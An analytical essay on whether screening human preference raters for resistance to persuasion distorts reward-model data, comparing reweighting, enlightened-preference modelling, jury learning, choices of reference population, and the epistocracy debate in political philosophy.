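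The usual repair for an unbalanced pool is to rebalance its groups with quotas or weighting. Quotas reserve places for each group during hiring. Weighting makes each choice from an under-represented group count for more when the developer later fits the reward model.

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, X and Y. In X, 40% of people pass the screen, and 60% favour A, both among those who pass and among those who fail. In Y, 20% pass, and 30% of the whole group favour A, compared with 45% of those who pass.

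| Data | Share of X | Share of Y | Favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| People who pass | 67% | 33% | 55% |
| People who pass, reweighted | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |

The weights make each choice by a member of Y count twice as much as one by a member of X. This balances the groups, but the result is still wrong by 7.5 points, and A still has a majority that it lacks in the population. Only 2.5 points of the original 10-point error came from having too few members of Y. The rest arose because the members of Y who pass have different preferences from those who don't, and weighting gives these unusual members more influence.

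A quota leads to the same 52.5%. To hire 20 raters from each group, the developer would have to test about 150 applicants, 50 from X and 100 from Y. Without the quota, testing about 133 would fill the 40 places.

Weighting costs precision instead, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

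Kish's effective sample size here is 0.89 of the number of raters, so 400 weighted raters give about as precise an estimate as 356 unweighted ones. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's figure reflects only the variation in the weights, not any remaining selection bias. By Meng's measure, which includes that bias, the same 400 raters are equivalent to a random sample of about 39 people. A developer who reported only Kish's figure would make the weighted data look about nine times as informative as they are.

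Election polls have the same problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a large survey on the 2024 US presidential election that used matching to make its sample resemble the population. The paper estimates that bias still reduced the survey's effective sample size by more than 99% in the largest states. For weighted surveys, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a version of Meng's measure that captures the bias that remains after weighting.

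Better weights would help if the developer knew what separates the members of Y who pass from those who fail. For example, half of Y might be secular and half religious. If 35% of the secular members pass and 50% of them favour A, while 5% of the religious members pass and 10% of them favour A, the group figures come out as before. Among people of the same group and religion, passing is then unrelated to preference, so weighting by both group and religion gives the true 45%.

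*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that an analysis can avoid selection bias if the chance of selection depends only on things the analyst has observed, which statisticians call missing at random. If selection also depends on unobserved preferences, such as a taste for long answers, weights based on the observed traits will leave some bias.

Even the right weights can make the reward model depend heavily on a few raters. In a pool of 240 raters who passed, only 10 would be religious members of Y, and each of their choices would have to count eight times as much as one by a member of X. This weighting would reduce Kish's effective sample size from 240 to 115. If two or three of those 10 people have unusual tastes, the reward model will learn those tastes as the preferences of a quarter of the population.

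Weighting people by the inverse of their chance of selection gives someone with a one-in-five chance a weight of five, so a small error in a low probability can produce a very large error in the weight. The method doesn't work with a fixed pass mark, because people below the mark have no chance of selection and weights can't restore people who aren't in the data. A developer could admit one in ten of the people who fail and count their choices ten times. That would recover the population's preferences, but it would also bring back the mistakes the screen was meant to exclude.

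### Estimating what people would choose if they were harder to persuade

Another possible explanation for the figures for X and Y is that many members of Y who fail the screen choose B because it is smooth but misleading. If so, the 45% support for A among those who pass is the support A would have across all of Y if its members were harder to mislead. The reweighted figure of 52.5% would then be the right target instead of an error.

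Political scientists have a method for a similar problem. Opinion surveys include many people who know little about politics, and some social groups know more than others. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 to simulate what the public would want if everyone were fully informed. Researchers call these simulated preferences enlightened preferences. Althaus's later book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, places them in a tradition that defines people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including hindsight.

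Pollsters had already tried something close to a screen. They asked questions hard enough to make many people answer "don't know", then ignored those people. As Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) reports in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, Althaus objected that the people this removes come mostly from certain demographic groups, whose needs and values the remaining respondents may not represent. The simulation keeps everyone in the data and changes only their knowledge. A developer could adapt it to raters as follows:

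1. Give the persuasion test to a broad sample of people and record their scores, along with traits such as age, education, politics and religion.
2. Have everyone judge the same kinds of comparison, including the people who would fail the screen.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts each choice from the person's score and traits. To allow resistance to matter more in some groups than in others, the model needs terms that combine the score with group membership.
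4. For each person, raise the score to a chosen level, keep every other trait the same, and calculate the new probability of choosing A.
5. Average these probabilities over the reference population and train the reward model on the averages instead of the original choices.

The model compares people who have similar traits but different scores and uses the difference to adjust the opinions of the rest, rather than giving everyone the opinions of the highest scorers. In Althaus's later work, which Ahlstrom-Vij summarises, full information changed the public's overall position by 6.5 percentage points on the average survey question. The probability that an individual held a particular view changed by more, 12.8 points on average, because many of the individual changes cancelled out in the overall figure.

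The score should measure discernment, because if it measured only resistance to persuasion, setting it to its maximum would simulate a population of stubborn people. But short tests of discernment are noisy, and noise in the score generally makes its estimated effect too small, so a developer using a short test would tend to correct too little.

The method also needs many people. Ahlstrom-Vij applies it to the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a model with 67 parameters fitted to 1,467 complete survey responses. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 10 responses per parameter, or 670 here, and preferably many more. A team of 40 raters, like InstructGPT's, would be far too small even if each rater judged thousands of pairs, because it would contain only 40 combinations of score and traits.

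The result also depends on which traits the model holds constant. In the referendum data, 49.4% of respondents had supported remaining in the EU. Depending on the model, full information raised this to:

- 54.5% with demographic traits, party identity and union membership held constant;
- 55.7% with demographic traits alone;
- 51.9% when the first model also included a measure of authoritarian attitudes.

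Ahlstrom-Vij argues for holding constant the traits that make people who they are politically, but not every attitude, because better information might change some of them. He suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models when people disagree about which to use. All three models here move support in the same direction, but the largest effect is two and a half times the smallest.

For groups X and Y, the estimates depend on which traits the model includes. A model that includes only each person's group and whether they passed estimates that 45% of Y would favour A if everyone passed, which gives 52.5% for the population. If religion explains the whole difference, a model that also includes religion gives 30% for Y and 45% for the population. A developer who left religion out would mistake the effect of a change in religion for the effect of greater resistance to persuasion.

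The developer could help distinguish the two by giving a random half of the raters feedback on when an AI had misled them. If these trained raters then chose A more often than the others, persuasion would be a plausible cause of the original difference. If the training made them harder to mislead but didn't change their choices between A and B, the original difference would probably reflect values or some other trait.

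The main objection to estimated preferences is that nobody has expressed them. If 30% of Y chose A and the model estimates 45%, the developer has in effect reversed the choices of at least 15 in every 100 members of the group. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people's real preferences are their informed ones. He imagines a voter who supports cutting immigration only because she believes it will help the economy. If she learns that it would hurt the economy, she may regret her vote and say it wasn't what she wanted.

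This reply works fairly well for a rater who chose a confident explanation of a user's tiredness because she believed a false claim about vitamins, since she would probably accept the correction. It works less well for a rater who chose a gentle answer over a blunt one and believed nothing false. New information can give people reasons to change their minds, but someone with a higher resistance score has a different disposition, and a rater has no obvious reason to adopt that person's taste.

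The estimate can also contain errors that nobody notices. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people can reasonably suspect that education correlates with unknown biases, even after researchers control for the known ones. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that political models can test knowledge directly instead of relying on education, but accepts that any measure could have hidden biases. 200 Proof Liberals' *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), which defends enlightened preferences as a way of counting votes, concedes that the correction for demographic influences may be imperfect. It proposes that the government publish the raw votes so outsiders can check the calculation. A developer could likewise publish raters' original choices next to the adjusted ones, with identifying details removed.

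### Jury learning

Jury learning models each rater separately and requires the developer to state whose judgments count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Jury Learning* for detecting toxic comments, where groups often disagree and a standard model follows the majority.

The developer first trains a model to predict how each person in the dataset would rate a new comment. The model uses a numerical summary of the comment and information about the individual rater and the groups she belongs to. The developer then describes a jury, for example six seats for women and six for men. The system fills the seats at random with raters who fit the description, predicts each one's score and averages the scores. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result and how much the results varied.

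The developer can also ask for the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the decision. This would be useful for studying a screen, because if replacing one juror who passed the screen with one who failed would reverse a result, the screen determines that result.

Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. A standard model predicted individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, with an average error of 0.90. Adding the rater's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity reduced it further to 0.61. More than two thirds of the improvement came from knowing who the rater was, which is another reason why demographic quotas capture only part of the disagreement among raters.

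Jury learning also made the errors more equal across groups. The standard model's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for jury learning. But jury learning makes up for sparse data by using data from similar raters, and Gordon and colleagues warn that it can rely on them too much when a group is small. With only 10 religious members of Y in the data, its predictions for them could depend heavily on what secular members chose.

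For preference data, the model would have to predict which of two answers each rater would choose. The developer could then train the language model on the jury's average verdict. The developer would need an anonymous identifier for each rater, a record of her traits and screening score, and enough of her judgments to learn her preferences. In the toxicity dataset, everyone had rated at least 20 comments. A short survey when raters start work would easily collect most of this information, apart from the screening score.

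The data must also include people who fail the screen. If a jury were split equally between X and Y but drawn only from people who passed, average support for A would be 52.5%, the same as with reweighting. If Y's seats instead went to randomly chosen members of Y, four in five of them would have failed the screen, and average support for A would be the true 45%. The developer could also vary the jury by question, as Gordon and colleagues suggest for comments about particular groups. Raters with high discernment could judge factual questions, and a cross-section of the population could judge questions of taste.

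Jury learning also produces judgments that nobody has made, because a model predicts the votes of jurors, most of whom never see the answers. But these predictions are easier to check than enlightened preferences. A developer can show a juror the two answers and see whether she chooses as the model predicted, but can't observe what she would choose if she had always been harder to persuade.

Whoever uses the method has to decide who should be on the jury. Gordon and colleagues analysed juries designed by 16 moderators of online communities. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. These choices changed 14% of the decisions about which comments were toxic. Most of the moderators deliberately gave more seats to the groups that the sample comments targeted instead of mirroring the general population.

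## Whose preferences the training signal is meant to reflect

A pool of raters can represent one population well and another badly. A pool with equal numbers of men and women matches the adult public but not the heaviest users of AI, who are more often men. The developer therefore has to name the reference population, the people whose preferences the data should reflect, before anyone can say whether screening raters for resistance to persuasion distorts the data. It could choose the product's users, everyone its answers affect, or the public of one country or of the world. It could also train towards its own written specification, or towards what people would want if they were better informed and had thought carefully.

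### Three requests and their correct parts

Some parts of an answer are right or wrong whatever anyone prefers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. It calls an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

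Three invented requests show how much the mix can vary. A parent asks an assistant to check a 15 ml dose of syrup for a 20 kg child. The label recommends 10 mg per kilogram, and the syrup contains 100 mg per 5 ml. Another user wants a joke about Catholics and confession for a wedding speech. A third asks whether their country should ban abortion after 12 weeks.

| Request | Parts with a correct answer | Parts without one |
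|---|---|---|
| Dose | The child needs 200 mg, or 10 ml, so 15 ml is too much | How sternly to warn the parent; whether to add a referral to a pharmacist |
| Joke | Whether it describes confession accurately; how many Catholics it would offend | Whether it is funny; how much offence is acceptable |
| Abortion | What the law is now; how many abortions take place after 12 weeks | The moral status of the fetus; how much weight a woman's freedom to decide should have; whether the assistant should recommend a policy |

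The choice of population makes no difference for the parts with a correct answer, because 15 ml is too much whoever the raters represent. Screening raters for discernment improves these judgments whichever population is chosen, but screening only for resistance to persuasion may not, since a rater who has miscalculated the dose will also resist a correct explanation.

Some facts are easier for one group to judge than for another. How many Catholics a joke would offend is a factual question, but Catholics are better placed than most people to answer it. Selecting raters with a reflection test that religious people pass less often could make the pool worse at this judgment, even if each rater is harder to mislead.

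The definitions by Sorensen and colleagues also have the weakness that persuasion can change what counts as reasonable. If an AI convinced much of the public that abortion carries a medical risk it doesn't carry, the claim would count as reasonable because many people agreed with it. The definition allows further restrictions, and for factual claims a developer would need to add a restriction based on evidence instead of agreement.

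### Users, everyone affected, and the public

Anthropic (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States, conducted in late 2025. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. This group was more often young, male, urban, employed and college-educated. Nearly two thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public, and they worried less about every harm in the survey. Yet their views on which areas of AI the government should regulate were nearly the same as everyone else's. A group can therefore differ from the public in demographics and attitudes and still agree with it on a particular question.

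A developer that wants the training signal to reflect its users' preferences has to decide whether to weight users or conversations equally. If the 6% had ten times as many conversations per person as the rest of the population, they would account for 39% of all conversations. Feedback buttons in a live product would then overrepresent what this small and unusual group likes.

If the training signal is meant to reflect users' preferences, screening raters for resistance to persuasion distorts the data wherever users who would pass the screen want different answers from those who would fail. This may happen even when the screen seems to make the raters more representative. For example, an arithmetic reflection test passes more men than women, which could bring the pool's gender balance closer to that of heavy users. But the men who pass may not want the same jokes, or the same tone in a dosage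 warning, as the men who use the product.

The person who sends a request is often not the person with the most at stake. A child takes the syrup the user asks about, Catholic guests hear the joke the user requests, and an answer on abortion may influence a vote on a law that applies to millions of other people. Nobody has a list of everyone affected to sample from, and the list would change with every request. The developer would also have to decide whether people with more at stake should count for more. The moderators who gave extra jury seats to the targets of toxic comments evidently thought they should.

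A resistance screen is harder to defend for this candidate than for the other four. Easily persuaded people have the most to lose from a manipulative assistant, and the screen removes them from the group that decides how assistants should behave. Whether their weaker judgment could justify excluding them is a separate moral question.

If the target is a national public, the difference in average preference between people who pass the test and the whole population directly measures the distortion. If the target is the world's public, even a pool that represents Americans perfectly provides little information about everyone else's preferences, and the United States has only about 4% of the world's people. The test may also skew the pool by different amounts in different countries, since the link between low reflection scores and social conservatism is stronger in some societies than in others.

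Even a perfectly representative sample of the public wouldn't settle how the assistant should answer the abortion question. If 60% of a country favours a ban after 12 weeks, it doesn't follow that the assistant should recommend one. Many people in that majority might prefer an answer that sets out both sides, but a rater who has to choose between an essay for the ban and an essay against it can't record that preference.

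### The developer's written specification

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution to describe how their models should behave. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the Model Spec to case law because it pairs each principle with examples of allowed and disallowed answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Claude's constitution explains Anthropic's values at greater length, and Anthropic calls it "the final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave".

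If the training signal is meant to reflect such a document, raters should apply it, and their own tastes are a source of error. The pool doesn't need to represent anyone, so a screen's demographic effects don't matter as long as the document determines the correct rating. Screening for resistance to persuasion could even improve the data if the people who pass apply the rules more accurately. But the developer can test accuracy more directly by comparing each candidate's judgments with those of the people who wrote the document, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

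But written principles leave many judgments open. Buyl and colleagues measured how often this happens in two public datasets of human comparisons about safety, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles, such as being helpful, avoiding racism and sexism, and protecting free speech. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle, or that there was no clear difference.

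In 15% to 20% of pairs the principles conflicted, meaning that each answer followed at least one principle better than the other did. Buyl and colleagues give the example of two replies, "take an aspirin", which is more helpful, and "see a doctor", which better follows a rule to refer people to experts. The rater then decides which principle matters more. The dosage request has the same conflict if one answer gives the parent the correct 10 ml and the other says only to ask a pharmacist.

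Even when every principle that distinguished the two answers favored the same one, raters chose the other in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and, for general preference, in 14.4% of cases in the Peking University data. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but that may be too harsh. The raters had not been working from this list of principles, and Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. As a rater, it contradicted its own reading of the principles in less than 1% of cases, but this consistency does not show that its readings were correct.

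When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, the raters sided most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They sided least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This order isn't surprising, because this part of the data was about avoiding harm. Raters with these priorities might well reject a joke about confession that other people, including some Catholics, would enjoy.

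The reward models matched the raters' priorities more closely than the language models did. Two reward models that the researchers trained on Anthropic's data ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The language models trained with those reward models differed from the raters on 71% and 44% of the pairs, close to the 69% and 39% before that training. If this is typical, changing the raters may change the finished model less than it changes the reward model. But the researchers tested the language models by having them choose between two answers, and their priorities may differ when they write their own.

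Careful raters should break clear rules less often, so screening raters could make the data more faithful to the document. But when principles conflict, screening only replaces one group's priorities with another's, and the developer has no basis in the document for preferring either. OpenAI or Anthropic could write more detailed rules for such cases, but Buyl and colleagues point out that narrower principles may leave more pairs that no principle covers.

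### What people would want after careful thought

The most promising defence of the screen is that the training signal should reflect what people would want after careful thought, and that careful thinkers have already done that thinking. On this view, the people who pass aren't a biased sample of the public, because their answers are the ones everyone else would give after more thought.

This argument relies on two premises. The first is that people who tend to think carefully did so about the question they were rating, which a high score on a trait questionnaire doesn't establish. The second is that people who fail the screen would reach the same preferences if they thought as carefully. Without the second premise, the ratings reflect only the preferences of careful thinkers.

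Suppose a share p of the population passes the screen, and a share a of those people favours answer A and would still do so after further thought. Among people who fail, a share b favours A now and a share b* would favour it on reflection. Then:

reflective preference of the population = p × a + (1 − p) × b*

error from using only people who pass = (1 − p) × (a − b*)

error from using everyone's current preferences = (1 − p) × (b − b*)

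Data from people who pass are closer to the target than data from everyone only if reflection would close more than half of the gap between a and b. In the earlier top-quarter example, 56% of those who pass favour A, compared with 43% of those who fail. If reflection raised the second group to 56%, the screened pool would match the target exactly. If it raised them only to 47%, the population's reflective preference for A would be 49%. The screened pool would then overstate support for A by seven points, while everyone's current preferences, at 46%, would understate it by three.

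The premise can hold even if careful thinkers disagree with each other. They could split 56 to 44, as long as everyone else would split the same way after reflection.

The premise is very plausible for the dosage calculation. A parent who works through the label again should arrive at 10 ml, whatever her thinking style. There is much less reason to expect agreement about the joke. A devout Catholic who thinks longer about it may conclude that it trivialises a sacrament, and a secular guest who does the same may conclude that it is harmless, because they started from different values. On abortion, better information could lead people to agree on how many take place after 12 weeks and why, but people who have thought about the moral question for decades still disagree.

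To test the premise, researchers could record the preferences of people who pass and people who fail, then give a random half of each group more time, checked facts and the best arguments for each answer. Everyone would judge the same pairs again some weeks later. If the premise holds, the gap between the groups should shrink by more than half among those who could reflect, mainly because the people who fail changed their choices. Those people should also still endorse their new choices when asked why they changed.

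The people who fail the screen are by definition easy to persuade, so they might move towards the careful thinkers only because somebody presented that side well. The experiment would therefore need two more groups, one that hears a stronger case for A and one that hears a stronger case for B. If people who fail move just as readily in either direction, the experiment has again measured how easily they are persuaded, and gives little evidence of what they would want on reflection.

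Existing evidence doesn't settle the matter. The conspiracy experiments show that facts can correct false beliefs, which supports the premise only for factual questions. Simulations of a fully informed public compare people with different levels of knowledge and don't follow anyone as they reconsider. *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI's report on a survey of public preferences about its models, acknowledges that participants judged answers in isolation and that the survey methods would need to allow more time for deliberation.

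### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

So far the target has been a single set of preferences. Pluralistic alignment aims instead to design AI systems that serve people who hold differing values. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could do this:

- An **Overton-pluralistic** model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. Asked about a ban on abortion after 12 weeks, it would set out the main positions and the reasons for each.
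- A **steerable** model faithfully takes on a viewpoint that the user or developer specifies. It could write the confession joke as a practising Catholic might tell it.
- A **distributional** model gives each answer as often as a stated population would. If 46% of that population favours A, the model gives A 46% of the time.

The dosage calculation has one correct answer, so it needs none of these. Presenting 15 ml as another point of view would be the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues warn about.

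For the Overton form, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people and keeping answers with some minimum level of support. Suppose the minimum is 5%, and 6% of the public holds a particular religious view on abortion. If people with that view pass a screen at half the average rate, they make up only 3% of the pool, and their view disappears from the model's answers. The screen might also remove a false medical claim that had gained 6% support through persuasion, so a developer would have to check which views had disappeared before deciding whether the screen had improved or distorted the answers.

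For a steerable model, who judges each viewpoint matters more than the rater pool's overall balance. A practising Catholic can tell whether her parish would laugh at a joke. If the only Catholics who pass a reflection test are unusually secular, the model may learn a version of Catholic humour that most Catholics don't recognise.

A distributional model directly reproduces the shift in the pool. In the top-quarter example, it would give A 56% of the time instead of 46%. This ten-point error is much smaller than the one ordinary training with a weak penalty could produce from the same pool.

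Ordinary training appears to make models less representative in this sense even when raters are not screened. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with Americans' answers, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. The distance rose after alignment training, from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models. These models are now old, and the effect was small for GPT-3.

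Sorensen and colleagues also propose benchmarks that score each rater's satisfaction with a model separately, then combine the scores using rules that range from a simple average to counting only the least satisfied person. The latter rule is meant to protect minorities, but it fails if the developer chooses the raters. Suppose three raters score a model 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The combined score under this rule is 0.2, but it rises to 0.8 if the screen removes the third rater. Removing raters can never lower the combined score, so a screen can make a model look fairer even when the model's answers stay the same.

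*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce a range of views by itself. An earlier system combined a base model with several models trained for particular communities, then used another model to summarise the results. The newer method needs no separate summary, but somebody still has to decide which answers belong in the range.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim of pluralism is incomplete without a statement of whose preferences define success. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a human population to check it against. All four that tested the Overton form used a whole population as the reference, and none of them checked whether a model covered the range of views within a country or a social group.

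Wu and Bodhwani show why this matters with a hypothetical example of two equal-sized groups. In the first group 80% choose A, and in the second 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% but is wrong by 60 points about each group. A developer who reweighted a screened pool until its overall figures matched the public's could make the same kind of mistake without noticing.

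Two other works raise related criticisms. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models apply an organisation's own policy when they make decisions for it. In one domain, models reached similarly accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the policy's reasoning. Checking only the answers could therefore hide which values a model was applying. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says the question of whose values to use is important and unaddressed. It also describes a dataset that simulates 1,500 users with invented profiles. Such simulations are cheap, but Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating them as equivalent to measurements of real people.

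### What developers have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a paper on the exercise, describes how the researchers chose the sample to represent US adults by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance it by race because the survey company's data did not allow it. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275, and cast 38,252 votes.

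Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* used two screening questions to admit only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had recently read news about it. In pilots without these questions, people were confused and submitted off-topic or meaningless statements. The researchers assumed the screen would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having recently read about and discussed generative AI. The participants' rules put more emphasis on clear, accessible answers than Anthropic's did, and the people who found the task confusing might have cared about that even more.

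The researchers then selected rules by consensus. They sorted participants into two opinion groups and multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. A statement needed a product of about 0.72, so 85% support in both groups was enough, but 95% in one and 70% in the other was not. They set the cutoff so that the public constitution contained as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own. Participants proposed that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither statement had enough support across both groups. This method finds rules that most people agree on and leaves disputes such as abortion to whoever judges the answers.

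About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The model trained on the public version showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and people found the two models about equally helpful and harmless. Both models' answers to political survey questions were closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. Anthropic used the same human feedback on helpfulness for both models, so the exercise changed the written principles but not the group of people whose comparisons were used to train the models to be helpful.

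OpenAI collected rankings instead of proposed rules. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For the later exercise, published in August 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

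Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure only partly measures support for the Model Spec, because it also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the document. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring English introduced selection bias and that it did not check its final proposals with the participants.

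According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale targeting. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

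The refusal shows a limit of preference data that choosing different raters wouldn't remove. A rater who ranks four answers to one prompt can judge whether a tailored political message is well written or misleading. But however hard she is to persuade, she can't see what happens when a campaign sends millions of such messages.

More recent projects, such as the Community Alignment dataset from Zhang and colleagues, also record why people prefer an answer, which would help developers judge a screen for persuadable raters. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, paired contested prompts with criteria written by participants. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that the researchers had not used to derive them. If a similar project also gave participants a persuasion test, a developer could compare the reasons given by people who pass and people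 who fail. Among those who fail, excluding someone who cites a false claim about a dose removes a mistake, but excluding someone who says that a joke mocks something sacred removes an objection that a better grasp of the facts wouldn't answer.

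## Whether better judgment can justify exclusion

Developers who screen raters for resistance to persuasion turn people away because they expect them to judge badly. Political philosophers have long debated whether a country may do the same to voters. They call a system that gives political power, wholly or more heavily, to knowledgeable people an epistocracy. The argument for the screen has much the same structure as the argument for epistocracy:

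1. Resistance to persuasion improves a person's judgment.
2. Resistant raters therefore judge better than other raters.
3. A pool of resistant raters therefore produces better training data.
4. The developer is therefore justified in excluding everyone else.

The philosophers wrote about elections, so applying their arguments to raters is an inference that may fail where rating differs from voting. The first premise also needs correcting, because in the persuasion experiments, resistance by itself would improve accuracy only if the AI was usually wrong when it disagreed with people. The rest of the argument is easier to assess if the first premise holds, so suppose the developer has a test for a trait, such as discernment, that does improve judgment.

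### A right to competent judges

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) imagines criminal trials in which one jury ignores the evidence, another relies on wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and a third convicts a defendant for being Muslim. He argues that enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. He generalises from such cases to a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision that incompetent or morally unreasonable people made, or that anyone made in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

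Brennan applies the principle to voters as well, because they choose governments, which impose high-stakes decisions on people who can't refuse them. Each vote is a small share of power over other people, and he thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. He would restrict voting to people who can show sufficient competence, for example in an exam on basic social science and the candidates.

Applied to raters, Brennan's principle supports a minimum standard, which is a much weaker screen than a top-quarter cutoff. He argues only that incompetent and unreasonable people should not rule, not that experts should. A developer could use his argument to remove the most gullible 2% of applicants, but would need another argument for turning away the other 73% who miss a top-quarter cutoff, since many of them may judge competently.

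Brennan's principle also applies to each decision separately. A jury can't excuse one careless verdict by pointing to all the cases it decided well. Similarly, a rater who passes a screen before she starts work may still fall for a particular answer afterwards. If she explains her choices in writing, the developer can discard one that depends on a false claim about a dose and keep the rest. The principle concerns only how people reach decisions, so it gives the developer no reason to discard a choice merely because most raters disagree with it.

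### Estlund's objections

David Estlund accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some people know more of them than others, but he denies that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. A nutritionist may know which diet would be best for a client, but that doesn't entitle her to force the client to follow it. Brennan replies that his argument only disqualifies people who would exercise power badly and doesn't promote experts.

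Estlund also holds that power over others needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people may agree that some voters are incompetent but disagree about how to identify them. Brennan gives the example of a voter who knows nothing about the candidates and would fail the exam, but may choose well by following her clever and reasonable sister. In another of his examples, a voter thinks one candidate is so dangerous to civil liberties that knowledge of economics doesn't matter in this election. A persuasion test for raters has similar problems. Someone who normally looks up surprising claims before believing them could fail a test that forbids looking anything up.

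In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund raises the demographic objection to giving educated people more power. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, quote his worry that educated people "may disproportionately have epistemically damaging features" that cancel out the benefits of education. He argues that race, class and gender bias even people who have goodwill towards everyone, and that extra votes for some groups compound the effect. Correcting the balance of known groups might leave biases that nobody has identified. Estlund claims only that a reasonable person could worry that educated voters would choose worse, and that this is enough to defeat the justification for giving them more power.

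In another version of the demographic objection, unequal power is unjust whatever its results. Estlund doesn't hold this view, and he and Brennan agree that underrepresenting a group in the electorate is not necessarily objectionable in itself. But *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* explains why many people find the exclusion wrong in itself. Black and Hispanic Americans score lower than non-Hispanic white Americans on tests of political knowledge, and women score lower than men. Part of the racial difference comes from unequal access to schools and workplaces where people learn about politics. A voting exam would therefore take votes away from people because of a disadvantage they didn't choose, and it would give those who kept their votes a reason to leave that disadvantage in place. A minimum voting age doesn't have this problem, because nobody can stop a child from reaching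 it.

Fairness alone can't settle whether better judgment justifies exclusion, though. Estlund himself points out that deciding by coin flip is as fair in principle as deciding by vote. A developer who chose between answers by flipping a coin would treat every group equally but learn nothing about which answer was better.

Brennan concedes that an exam would fail Estlund's requirement of acceptability to all reasonable people, but he thinks universal suffrage is even more unjust. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick quote, he compares restricted suffrage to voting-age laws, which also draw a disputable line. He compares universal suffrage to enforcing every jury verdict, including those known to be incompetent. This defence depends on the second step of the argument, that competent voters make better decisions.

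### Why a helpful trait may not identify better judges

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that the second step doesn't follow from the first. They compare it to inferring, from the fact that statins reduce the risk of heart disease, that people who take statins have a lower risk than people who don't. That doesn't follow, because doctors prescribe statins to people whose risk is already high. If a statin cuts a patient's risk from 20% to 15%, and people without a prescription have a risk of 5%, the patient benefits but is still three times as likely as they are to fall ill.

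Knowledge could likewise improve every voter's decisions even if knowledgeable voters chose worse on average. This would happen if whatever leads people to acquire knowledge also makes them more likely to choose badly. Ingham and Wiens call such a factor a confounder, and the resulting error about the effect of knowledge is a form of selection bias.

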